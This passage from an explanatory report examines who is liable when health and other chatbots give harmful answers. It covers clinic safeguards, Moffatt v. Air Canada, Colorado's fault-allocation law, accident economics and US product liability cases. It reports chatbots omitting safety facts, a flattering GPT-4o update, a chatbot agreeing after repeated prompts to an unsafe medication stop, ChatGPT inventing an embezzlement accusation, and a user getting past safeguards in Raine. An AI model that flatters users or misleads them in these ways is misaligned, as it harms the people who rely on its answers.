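For the metformin question, the chatbot could show a short form before it answers, asking "Since yesterday, have you had vomiting, diarrhoea or a fever, or been unable to drink?" The patient can tick a box without knowing why these symptoms matter. The form shouldn't ask about her kidney function, because the clinic already has the figure and she may misremember it. Unnecessary questions also make patients more likely to give up on the form.

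Developers can train models to ask such questions, but a form presents the same one every time. Its weak point is the trigger, because software that looks for drug names will detect "metformin" but miss "my sugar tablets". The form also has to cover enough topics. Questions about medicines or lifestyle produced 18 of the 30 unsafe answers, so a form for those two topics alone would have missed the other 12.

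### Instructions and approved sources

In the nine unsafe answers about drugs, the chatbot left out something the patient needed to know. More facts from the patient would not necessarily have fixed that. The clinic can address these omissions in the system prompt, for instance by requiring every answer about metformin to explain when to pause it. Yu and colleagues recommend rules of this kind, along with a ban on fixed personal prescriptions when clinical facts are missing. They doubt that general disclaimers would do much about omissions.

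The instruction should name the drug and the fact to ask about, because general instructions to seek clarification worked badly in Li and colleagues' experiments.

A deployer can also make answers easier to read. By one common readability formula, the six chatbots' answers required between 12 and 14 years of schooling on average, well above the researchers' benchmark of six. The clinic can instruct the model to write more simply, but Yu and colleagues cite a study in which simplifying health information introduced errors, so a nurse should check a sample of the simpler answers.

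With retrieval, the product searches a set of approved documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. This should reduce unsupported claims, but the matches also depend on the patient's wording. "Should I still take my metformin?" will probably bring up the leaflet that says to take the tablets with food. It may not bring up the leaflet on what to do when ill, because her message doesn't mention illness. The form should therefore come before the search, so that the search can use her answers.

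In *Can we blame a chatbot if it goes wrong?*, Kang (2024) points out that retrieval can also fail, because the database may contain errors or the search may return irrelevant passages. Kang adds database providers to the companies that might be held responsible for a bad reply.

### Handing over to a nurse

If the patient ticks "vomiting", the chatbot should tell her to pause the metformin. It should also pass the conversation and her latest blood test results to a nurse. At night, it should give her the number of a staffed urgent line.

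A cardiology trial gives some evidence that specialists catch a model's errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, Google's experimental medical model. A cardiologist supervising the model usually spotted such details, and the two together made fewer errors overall.

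The clinic can't expect quite the same protection, because the nurse reviews only the conversations the chatbot passes on. If the patient never sees the form and the model answers confidently, no nurse will know anything is wrong. Basing the hand-over on the patient's symptoms is therefore safer than basing it on how unsure the model sounds.

### Testing with patients and reviewing incidents

Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with real users before any public release in healthcare. The clinic should watch what patients type and ask them what they would do next. In that British experiment, people tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care, with or without a chatbot. If a tester reads "ring us today" and plans to wait until Monday, the clinic has found a problem that it would miss by reviewing only the chatbot's answers.

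Small tests usually miss rare problems. The FDA suggests 15 testers for each group of users. A test of that size has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of revealing a fault that affects one patient in ten, but only about a 14% chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred.

Rare faults have to be found while the chatbot is in use, and the clinic is better placed than the developer to find them because it sees its patients again. If the woman ends up in hospital, the developer will probably never hear about her, but her doctor can ask whether she used the chatbot and find the conversation. The clinic can then search its records for other metformin questions that got the same reply, ring those patients and correct the rule.

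*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a programme that tested models' outputs during real use in healthcare. Over three years, the programme's measure of safety rose from 80% to 99%, though better models may account for part of that gain.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer told Air Canada about an error in its chatbot, and the airline promised to fix it but refused to pay for the customer's loss. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024).

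After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund in time. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the linked page and said that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

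To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for its whole website, including the chatbot. The airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its site against another. It had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

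The decision's legal weight is limited. Business Law Today notes that it did not come from a court, and Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental development of the law. Air Canada failed to file the contract terms it relied on, so the decision does not settle whether a clear term would have protected the airline. Air Canada also did not explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model.

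By the same reasoning, the kidney clinic could hardly defend a wrong answer by pointing to the correct leaflet elsewhere on its site. However, the airline's answer was wrong for every customer, whereas "keep taking your metformin" is right for most patients. To win, the woman would have to show that a careful clinic would have asked whether she was ill or included the warning anyway. The nurses' experience on the phone would help her, because it shows the clinic could have expected the omission.

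### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between the airline and whoever built the chatbot. A new Colorado law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, addresses that division for discrimination claims. It covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's access to jobs, homes, loans, insurance, education, healthcare and essential government services. If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's discrimination laws, fault "shall be allocated among deployers and developers based on their relative fault".

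Suppose a letting agent asks a tenant-screening tool, "This applicant probably won't pay, right?" The tool agrees, and it does so more readily for applicants of one ethnic group. A court could hold both the agent and the developer liable, but the developer only if the agent used the tool in a way the developer had intended, documented, marketed or agreed to in a contract. The act creates no new power to reduce the applicant's compensation for their own share of fault.

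The act provides no formula for dividing responsibility. A court would therefore have the same difficulty dividing it as an investigator who finds that most errors required both a leading prompt and a model susceptible to it.

The act would not help the patient with the metformin question, because she has suffered an injury rather than discrimination, and advice about a tablet isn't a decision about her access to care. The act also excludes chatbots that only provide information, as long as nobody markets or sets them up for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids using them that way. A second Colorado law would at least limit how the clinic describes its chatbot. It prohibits presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's service, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

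Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, so no court has used the allocation rule yet. It replaces a 2024 act that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains that the new version drops the earlier duty of reasonable care. The law firm adds that the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the detailed rules, but the new act's clause on the date contains no such condition.

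Business groups complained about the tight timetable at a hearing on 26 October, Law360 reported in *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules appear, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the date in *A view from DC* on 20 November.

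### "We can't inspect or retrain the model"

Deployers can find many of a model's faults by testing it, even though they usually only rent the model and can't see how it works or retrain it. Yu and colleagues collected answers from the six chatbots through public websites in under three weeks and found 30 that could hurt someone. The clinic could have asked the metformin question a hundred times before launch and counted how often the reply mentioned vomiting.

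The clinic could also have chosen another model, but comparing models takes many test questions. If ChatGPT's and Doubao's true rates of unsafe answers were the 7% and 17% found in the study, the clinic would need to ask each model roughly 180 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The defence is stronger when the developer changes the model after the clinic has tested it, or knows of a weakness and doesn't disclose it. It also has some force when a failure is very rare, because a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has only about a 26% chance of appearing in 300 test runs. Even then, the clinic chose to offer advice about medicines and could have put a form or a fixed answer in front of the model.

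### Documentation, contracts and indemnities

The developer's documentation affects both how safely the model is used and who is to blame when it fails. Suppose the developer tells a clinic in writing that the model often advises on diabetes drugs without asking about recent illness. The clinic can then add a form that asks about it, and if it doesn't, it is more at fault than if it had not been warned. A general warning such as "the model may make mistakes" gives the clinic nothing to act on and should do little to reduce the developer's share of the blame.

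Colorado's act will require developers of the tools it covers to tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and suitable human review, and to notify them of important updates within a reasonable time. Developers and deployers will also have to keep records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years. An investigator could use these records to identify which version of a model gave a disputed answer. A clinic that the act doesn't cover could ask for the same terms in its contract, plus notice *before* an update so it can repeat its tests.

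In a study of mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing liability between developer and deployer is mostly a matter for contract law, since the two companies can negotiate the split beforehand or settle it afterwards. That is reasonable for a large airline, but a small clinic is more likely to have to accept the developer's standard terms.

One such term is an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover another's losses from legal claims. Suppose a court awards the patient $200,000 and finds the clinic 60% at fault and the developer 40%. Without an indemnity, the clinic ultimately pays $120,000 and the developer $80,000. If the clinic has agreed to cover every claim arising from its use of the model, it pays the full $200,000. A $50,000 improvement that would have prevented the injury then saves the developer nothing, whereas without the indemnity it would have saved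 the developer $80,000. In principle the clinic could demand a lower price for taking on the risk, but it would have to know how often the model fails.

An indemnity, in which the clinic promises to cover the developer's losses, doesn't bind the patient, who never signed it. She can still sue the developer, and the indemnity may be worthless if the clinic goes bankrupt.

For discrimination claims, Colorado's act voids contract terms that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's acts or omissions. There is an exception for a developer that supplied the required documentation if the deployer used the tool for something the developer had not intended or agreed to. Both companies may still buy insurance. The exception gives developers a reason to write clear documentation, but also to define the intended uses narrowly. A deployer should therefore check that the contract names its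 intended task, because a clinic that builds a medication service on a model sold for "general information" may bear most of the risk.

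## Comparing the costs of user, deployer and developer precautions

Economists who study accident law usually start by asking who could have prevented an injury most cheaply, because every precaution takes time or money. They try to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, which usually means accepting some accidents. A contract can settle which company pays for a patient's injury without identifying who could have prevented it most cheaply.

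### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* traces the idea to Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. In an example from the economist Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), an accident would cost 100, and either the injurer could prevent it by spending 10 or the victim could by spending 20. Only the injurer should act, since the injurer's precaution costs less and a second one would add nothing.

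Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this reasoning to AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. They conclude that it favours holding the companies that provide the agents responsible, because users may be unable to recognise a defect and often couldn't fix one if they did. They add that the companies can't foresee every use, and that users would find it "impossibly costly" to anticipate everything an instruction should cover.

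How much effort a user's precaution takes depends heavily on what the user knows. The man with the tight chest could have mentioned the stairs in five seconds, but learning that they mattered might have taken him an evening of reading.

### The Hand formula

The Hand formula is a test for a single precaution. It comes from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of the loss P times its size L:

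B < P × L

This version works if the precaution removes the whole risk. Suppose a precaution costs $80 and the danger is a 2% chance of losing $10,000. It passes the test, because P × L is $200. But if it only lowers the chance to 1.5%, it saves $50 and isn't worth $80. For partial precautions, we have to compare the burden with the *reduction* in expected loss:

B < (P before − P after) × L

According to LSD.Law's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the court used the formula to find the barge's owner careless for leaving it unattended. The formula can therefore count against the person who suffered the loss, who is usually the user when a chatbot fails.

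In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) preferred to look for the cheapest cost avoider. One attraction is that a court need not work out the right precaution itself. It can place the loss on the party best able to find that precaution, which gives that party a reason to look for it. With chatbots, that party will often be the developer or a large deployer, because either can count failures across millions of conversations.

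### When both sides should take care

Few precautions against misleading prompts rule out failure completely, so choosing one party to act can leave cheap improvements unused. Shavell's model of two-sided care allows for this. If x is the company's spending on care, y is the user's, and p(x, y) is the chance of an accident given both, the aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y)L

Each side should spend more on care, including time and effort, as long as another dollar's worth reduces the expected loss by more than a dollar. Shavell illustrates the model with a loss of 100.

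| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Victim only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Injurer only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

Assigning care only to the cheapest avoider, here the injurer, gives a total of 13, while care by both lowers it to 11. In this example, each side's care also makes the other's more valuable. The victim's care reduces the expected loss by 3 when the injurer is careless and by 4 when the injurer is careful. Clarifying questions work in much the same way, because they help only if the user answers them properly. Other precautions overlap, so taking one makes the other less useful.

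### An invented example with ten million health chats

All the figures in this example are invented. A health chatbot handles 10 million chats a year from 2 million users. In 5 million of them the user leaves out something important, and 1% of those lead to a loss averaging $200:

5,000,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $10 million

One remedy is a ten-minute lesson in prompting. If users' time is worth $15 an hour, the lesson costs $2.50 per user, or $5 million in total. If the lesson prevents 10% of the harm, it saves $1 million.

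The chatbot could also ask a clarifying question. This costs $2 million to build and takes 20 seconds of the user's time in every chat, worth about $0.83 million across all chats. If it prevents 40% of the harm, it saves $4 million.

| Invented figures, first year | Cost | Harm prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson for users | $5.00 million | $1.00 million | −$4.00 million |
| Clarifying question | $2.83 million | $4.00 million | +$1.17 million |

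The lesson would break even if it prevented 50% of the harm, if the average loss were $1,000, or if it took two minutes and worked just as well. It would also pay for itself if the benefit lasted more than five years, but the experiments that compared trained with untrained people tested behaviour for a few days at most.

The question is not worthwhile if it prevents less than about 28% of the harm or takes more than 48 seconds to answer. The 40% figure for harm prevented is a guess, because Google's study of Fitbit users measured only the accuracy of diagnoses.

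Building the question costs a small service as much as a large one, so volume matters too. With these figures, the question pays for itself in the first year only if a service handles more than about 6.3 million chats. Ten deployers with a million chats each would together spend $20 million building ten versions to prevent $4 million of harm. It would be worthwhile if the developer built the question once for all of them. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) warns that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench the largest companies. A rule that made every small deployer build its own version could have that effect.

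Users bear nearly the whole cost of the lesson, while the company pays to build the question. A company that considers only its own budget may therefore prefer the lesson, even though it wastes $4 million overall.

User precautions may still be worthwhile once the question is in place. If a one-line reminder to mention what brings the symptoms on takes two seconds to read, it costs about $83,000 of users' time over 10 million chats. If it prevents 2% of the remaining $6 million of harm, it saves $120,000, so the cheapest arrangement includes a little care by users. The ten-minute lesson would now save only $600,000.

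### An invented example with a thousand legal filings

In another hypothetical example, lawyers file 1,000 documents written with AI, and 5% contain a fabricated citation. Each of these causes a loss of $10,000, shared among clients, opponents and the court, for a total of $500,000. Checking every filing costs $100 each, or $100,000 altogether, and prevents 90% of the losses, or $450,000, so the user's precaution is clearly worthwhile here.

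The main difference from the health example is that a lawyer knows what to check.

Checking would stop being worthwhile if fewer than about 1.1% of filings contained an invented citation, or if it cost more than $450 a filing. Someone without a subscription to a legal database could realistically pay more than that. At $100 per query, the highest price Liu and colleagues reported, checking 20 citations would cost $2,000.

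The result also depends on what the developer has done. Suppose the drafting tool looks up every citation and removes 80% of the invented ones before the lawyer sees the text. The remaining harm is $100,000, and checking would cost $100,000 to prevent $90,000 of it. But a lawyer who stopped reading the cases would also fail to notice real ones that don't support the argument, and this example leaves that harm out.

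### Users who know that someone else will pay

In Shavell's model, victims who receive full compensation stop taking care, because an accident no longer costs them anything. Injurers still take care, so the total cost of care and expected accident losses is 13, compared with 11 when both take care.

The remedy is to make compensation depend on the user's conduct. In the model, both sides take the right amount of care if a careless victim gets no compensation or a reduced amount (comparative fault), or if the injurer pays only when careless. These results assume that courts know how much care each side should take, which they often won't. A chat log shows the prompt but not how attentively the user read the answer.

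The worry about careless users is weakest where the harm is physical. Shavell notes that victims still have a reason to take care if money can't fully make up for their loss. No payment would make the man with the tight chest indifferent to a heart attack. The worry is stronger for a tenant who can recover every dollar of overpaid rent.

In an earlier article, *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) found that no liability rule in his model gives a perfect result when customers misjudge the danger of goods they use repeatedly, such as power mowers. Making the seller pay for injuries makes the price reflect the danger, but owners who will be fully compensated have no reason to mow less often. A chatbot subscription is similar because a user who has paid the monthly fee can ask as many risky questions as they like.

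### The economic case against product liability

Lawsuits are expensive. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that making companies liable to their own customers is often not worth the cost for widely sold products. Liability can make products safer, raise prices to reflect danger and compensate injured people. But companies already fear losing customers, regulators already set safety rules, and insurance already covers many losses, so we should count only the benefits liability adds to these. They estimate that legal and administrative costs come to about a dollar for each dollar an injured person receives.

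In one of their examples, Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982, a severe penalty without any lawsuit. They also report that liability raised the price of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus twenty-fold, and that over a million fewer preschool children were vaccinated, while the vaccine became no safer.

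ChatGPT is widely sold, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, without a court order. That supports Polinsky and Shavell's view when a fault is obvious to many users at once. But they accept that market pressure is weaker when harms are small, rare or hard to trace to the product. Many failures under misleading prompts cause harms of this kind, and users may even prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Regulators also don't have to approve general chatbots, as they do new drugs.

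Polinsky and Shavell also think the case for liability is stronger when the injured person is a stranger to the company. If a blogger falsely accuses someone based on a chatbot's answer, that person can't punish the developer by cancelling a subscription.

Few people will sue over a loss as small as $200. Shavell (2008) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that a company may then have too little reason to take even a cheap precaution. In the health example, suppose only one harmed user in 20 ever obtains compensation. The clarifying question would cost $2 million to build and prevent $4 million of harm, but it would save the company only $200,000 in payments. Shavell's formula corrects this by setting damages at the loss divided by the chance that the company has to pay, which gives $200 / 0.05 = $4,000 per successful claim. A regulator could instead require the company to ask the question,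 though it would need to know that the question works.

### Higher prices and withdrawn services

A higher price can be beneficial when it covers the average harm a product causes, because it discourages people who would gain less from the product than its full cost. But legal costs can raise the price too far. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a widget costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm, so anyone who values it above $11 should buy it. Legal costs of 40 cents on each side raise the effective price to $11.80, so a person who values the widget at $11.50 doesn't buy it.

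A company that runs a free chatbot can't cover its liability by raising the price, so it may drop the risky topic instead. In the health example, $6 million of harm remains after the clarifying question, or 60 cents a chat. If the company had to pay for all of it, plus legal costs of a third as much, each chat would cost it 80 cents. A company that earned 5 cents a chat from advertising would stop answering health questions, even if the average answer was worth $2 to the user. If the average answer was worth only 30 cents, closing the service would be right.

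Liability may hurt new products most. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that a new product can be safer than existing ones and still carry a new kind of risk. If courts treat new risks more harshly than familiar ones, they discourage products that would reduce harm overall.

### Fairness to the people harmed

These calculations treat a dollar of loss as equally bad whoever bears it. Fifty thousand people losing $200 each and ten people losing $1 million each both total $10 million, though the second could ruin ten families. Shavell leaves fairness out of most of his analysis for convenience, but accepts that people care whether a wrongdoer compensates the victim. He argues that taxes and benefits can correct unwelcome effects on income distribution. Taxes and benefits can help people on low incomes, but they are a poor way to identify people misled by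 a chatbot.

Even with the clarifying question, 30,000 of the 50,000 losses in the health example would still occur. If the company had taken every precaution worth its cost, a rule that makes only careless companies pay would leave those users with nothing, while everyone else would keep a cheap, convenient service. Polinsky and Shavell would rely mainly on insurance, which usually compensates people at lower cost than lawsuits do. But insurance helps only those who have it, and it often won't replace all of their lost wages. A fund could compensate all 30,000, careful and careless alike, for 60 cents a chat plus the cost of running it.

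## Applying United States product liability law

Without a compensation fund, the man with the tight chest has to sue if he survives his heart attack and wants the developer to pay. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so his chances depend partly on where he lives. Many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a summary of the rules that each state's courts can adopt, adapt or ignore. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 1998.

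In July 2026, De Vynck's *Who takes responsibility for AI?* reported that none of the lawsuits blaming chatbots for deaths and other harm had gone to trial. The best-known ruling was on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides whether that would be enough to win, so the plaintiff doesn't have to prove anything.

### Is a chatbot a product?

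Under strict liability, the seller of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. People harmed by a service usually have to prove carelessness. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption. It also includes things like electricity if they are distributed and used in a similar way. A chatbot isn't tangible, so a court has to decide whether its distribution and use are similar enough.

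The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* treated Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died had sued the app's maker. Courts generally don't treat ideas, words and images as products, so a reader can't bring a strict liability claim over what a book says. But an earlier Florida decision had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product because the claim concerned how the app worked, not what it expressed, and the *Garcia* court took the same approach.

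The man's claim fits this distinction awkwardly because the answer that hurt him, "quite possibly", is an expression. He would do better to argue that the developer trained the model to answer at once instead of asking, and did not screen messages for emergency symptoms before they reached the model. If the model failed to ask about effort in 40 of 100 fresh conversations, that would support him by showing that the problem is in how the system behaves and not just in one answer. The developer would reply that anyone can redescribe a bad answer as a bad design, so accepting his argument would leave little of the rule about ideas and words. *Garcia* doesn't settle this, because most of the features at issue there, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, had nothing to do with the content of an answer. The nearest parallel in that case is the characters' human mannerisms.

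The developer could also argue that the answer is speech protected by the First Amendment. The *Garcia* court was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls that analysis cursory, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, so the order remains one trial judge's view, which other courts can reject.

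OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, in response to three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. Another federal case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, includes a strict liability claim and survived an attempt to halt it in April 2026. The judge ruled on procedural grounds, doubting that a related case in state court would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

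If the court in the man's case decides that a chatbot is a service, he can still sue for negligence. In *Garcia*, the makers argued that they owed the boy no duty of care. The court held that they did on the facts alleged, because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

*Garcia* also bears on chatbots that one company builds on another's model. The mother sued Google too, alleging that Character.AI's model had originated there and ran on its computing infrastructure. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in integrating it and the integration causes the defect. The court found the allegations against Google sufficient. Under that rule, a developer that only supplied a general model to the kidney clinic would be liable for defects in the model, while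 one that helped design the clinic's chatbot might also be liable for its failure to ask about vomiting. Courts usually treat medical care as a service, so the patient would probably have to prove that the clinic itself was careless.

### Was a safer design available?

Section 2 of the Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when the seller could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk of harm by adopting "a reasonable alternative design", and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) covers missing or inadequate instructions and warnings.

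A tendency to produce a dangerous answer 8 times in 100 is present in every copy of the model, so it is part of the design. The developer might argue that the answer was a chance result, since chatbots choose their words partly at random, but that wouldn't help its defense much.

Courts usually compare the actual design with the alternative by weighing risks against benefits, which they call the risk-utility test. The man's alternative could be a chatbot that asks whether effort brings the tightness on. He doesn't have to build one. An expert's testimony may be enough, though a competing chatbot that already asked the question would be stronger evidence. The Google study by Breda and colleagues would help him, because the more accurate versions it tested had instructions to draw out more information.

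Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot receives a million messages a year about chest tightness. Replying to each with a question that takes 20 seconds to answer would cost users about $83,000 of their time at $15 an hour. If the question costs another $300,000 to build and gets one person to treatment early enough to avoid a $500,000 loss, it is worth having. But if it also sends 5,000 healthy people for tests that cost $1,000 each, the total cost is nearly $5.4 million, and the question has to prevent at least 11 such losses to be worthwhile.

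The developer is entitled to raise side effects like these. The Restatement's comments tell courts to consider the safety of the product as a whole, so an alternative that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury doesn't count if it creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Several methods for making models more robust would face this objection. For example, the premise checker that Wang and colleagues tested rejected many true assumptions along with the false ones, and a plaintiff who proposed it as a safer design would have to explain why those errors don't rule it out.

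Under Section 2, whether a product is defective depends on its condition when the seller distributed it. If the developer's next model asks about effort, that alone doesn't make the old one defective, though it does show that asking was possible. For a chatbot that changes every few weeks, the sensible date to use is probably the day of the conversation, but the drafters of the Restatement were thinking of goods that leave the factory once.

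Some states instead treat a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Florida's Supreme Court chose this consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to require proof of an alternative design. California allows either this test or its own version of risk-utility, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under that version, a plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. That would help the man a great deal, since the developer holds the test results and the conversations.

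It's hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot. The man would say he expected it to ask the question any clinic receptionist would have asked, and the developer would say everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. Oddly, the developer's argument would hold a chatbot with a worse reputation to a lower safety standard. California reserves the consumer expectations test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience (*Soule v. General Motors*, 1994), and a judge there could well decide that people can't judge a language model's training that way.

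### Why a warning may not be enough

The developer will point to its notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A comment in an older version of the Restatement would have helped the developer. It let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, and it treated a product as free of defects if the product was safe when they did.

Comment l to section 2 of the current version takes the opposite view. If the seller can reasonably design a risk out of the product, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. The comment reasons that users may not receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may lack the motivation to follow it. A warning is therefore not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". In the comment's example, a worker riding on the back of a garbage truck loses his balance and catches his foot in the compactor.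 The truck carried a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. Because a warning cannot stop a person from slipping, he can still argue that the truck needed a guard.

The man's omission is similar to that slip. The warning "Check important info" can't prompt him to mention the stairs, because he doesn't know they matter. In experiments, most general warnings of this kind had little effect. ISO 14971 ranks design above warnings for similar reasons.

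Comment l also favours developers, because an adequate warning is normally enough where no safer design is reasonable. For an obscure drug interaction, the law may therefore require only a clear warning from a general chatbot. The same reasoning does not extend to chest tightness, which is common, dangerous and known to every developer.

The man could also bring a claim for failure to warn. As the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained in *Garcia*, a plaintiff must show that the lack of a warning caused the injury, and someone who never read the label or already knew the risk can't do that. The mother in that case did not have to show that she had heeded warnings in the past. At the pleading stage, it was enough to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of the dangers. At trial, however, evidence from the experiments that people ignore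 general warnings would strengthen the man's design claim but weaken any claim that another general warning would have saved him. He should instead point to a specific sentence that the answer lacked, such as "If the tightness comes on with effort, see a doctor today."

### A case in which warnings protected the developer

Warnings counted for much more in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), which a trial court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, decided without a trial. The case was about defamation, not product liability. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, pasted parts of the complaint from a lawsuit into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open links, but when he tried again it produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, was accused of embezzlement.

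The judge ruled for OpenAI on several independent grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't read the link and OpenAI warned users that it could be wrong. Riehl himself soon established that the story was false and never published it. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he had to prove that OpenAI knew of the falsehood or was reckless about it, and he couldn't. He conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

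The decision helps developers, but less than its result suggests. ChatGPT's replies warned Riehl that his prompt was underspecified, whereas the man received no warning that his message was incomplete. Riehl was also an experienced user who had the real document. The warnings mattered because defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, but liability under section 2(b) depends on whether the company could reasonably have made the product safer. The judge did not hold that every user must check every answer, and a court in Munich has rejected such a duty. If Riehl had believed the story and printed it, Walters would have had a stronger case on at least two of these points.

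### Ordinary use, misuse and circumvented safeguards

Sellers are responsible only for uses they should reasonably foresee, and under the Restatement's comments they needn't guard against every conceivable abuse. Leaving a fact out of a health question is hardly abuse. Developers have read research in which ordinary people do this, and some have done that research themselves, so the man used the chatbot as its maker would expect.

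*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a much less ordinary use. The family of a 16-year-old blames his death on his long conversations with ChatGPT. According to De Vynck, OpenAI responded that he had circumvented its safeguards, and the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to contact a crisis line. Mondaq reports that the family's lawyers allege that the chatbot failed to disengage and that design choices meant to keep users engaged conflicted with its safety rules. By January 2026 the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether the design was defective or whether it caused the death.

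Even if OpenAI proves that the user got around the safeguards, that may not end the case. A court can consider misuse when it decides whether the design was defective, whether the defect caused the harm and how much blame the user bears. If a safeguard often fails when a user rephrases a request or persists, the maker can foresee that failure. The court would then have to ask how hard the safeguard was to defeat and how much a stronger one would have burdened other users.

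David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, offers a broader defence in De Vynck's article. He argues that nobody blames Microsoft when a money launderer uses Excel, and that an AI developer can't know exactly how people use its product either. The comparison is reasonable for criminals but works badly for the man, because Excel doesn't interpret chest pain and his use was lawful and entirely predictable. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State University cases. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A ruling for OpenAI on that point would have little bearing on a patient who hurts only himself by believing an answer.

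The woman who restarts conversations until a chatbot agrees she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets falls between these cases. A developer can foresee that some people will do this, but may have no reasonable way to stop someone who opens a new account each time.

### Whether the safer design would have prevented the injury

The man also has to show that the defect more likely than not caused his heart attack or made the harm worse. Good statistics about the chatbot may not be enough. Suppose a clarifying question would prevent 40% of such injuries. Of 100 people hurt by a chatbot that didn't ask it, 40 would have been spared, but each of the 100 can show only a 40% chance of being one of those 40. On those figures alone, all 100 would lose. Some states allow claims for the loss of a chance of recovery, though mostly against doctors.

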